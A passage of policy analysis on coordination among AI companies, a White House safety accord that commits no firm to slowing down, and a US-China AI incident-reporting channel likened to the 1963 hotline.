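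The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan, because in a stag hunt each company needs evidence that the others are holding back. Two companies have promised to admit evaluators, but that would help only if the evaluators could report their findings to competitors or the public. The second step is harder because competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on how fast to improve their products.

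President Trump could have removed that risk by backing a common rule, but he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI. The same day he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for safety, but none agreed to slow down. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

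After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", which suggests that it saw the subject more broadly. The closest nuclear precedent for the reporting channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A hotline can stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, which would matter a great deal if either side came to rely on sabotage as a deterrent. But it does not limit what either side builds. Even the slight limits agreed in 1963 required a separate treaty, which covered tests that both sides could detect.
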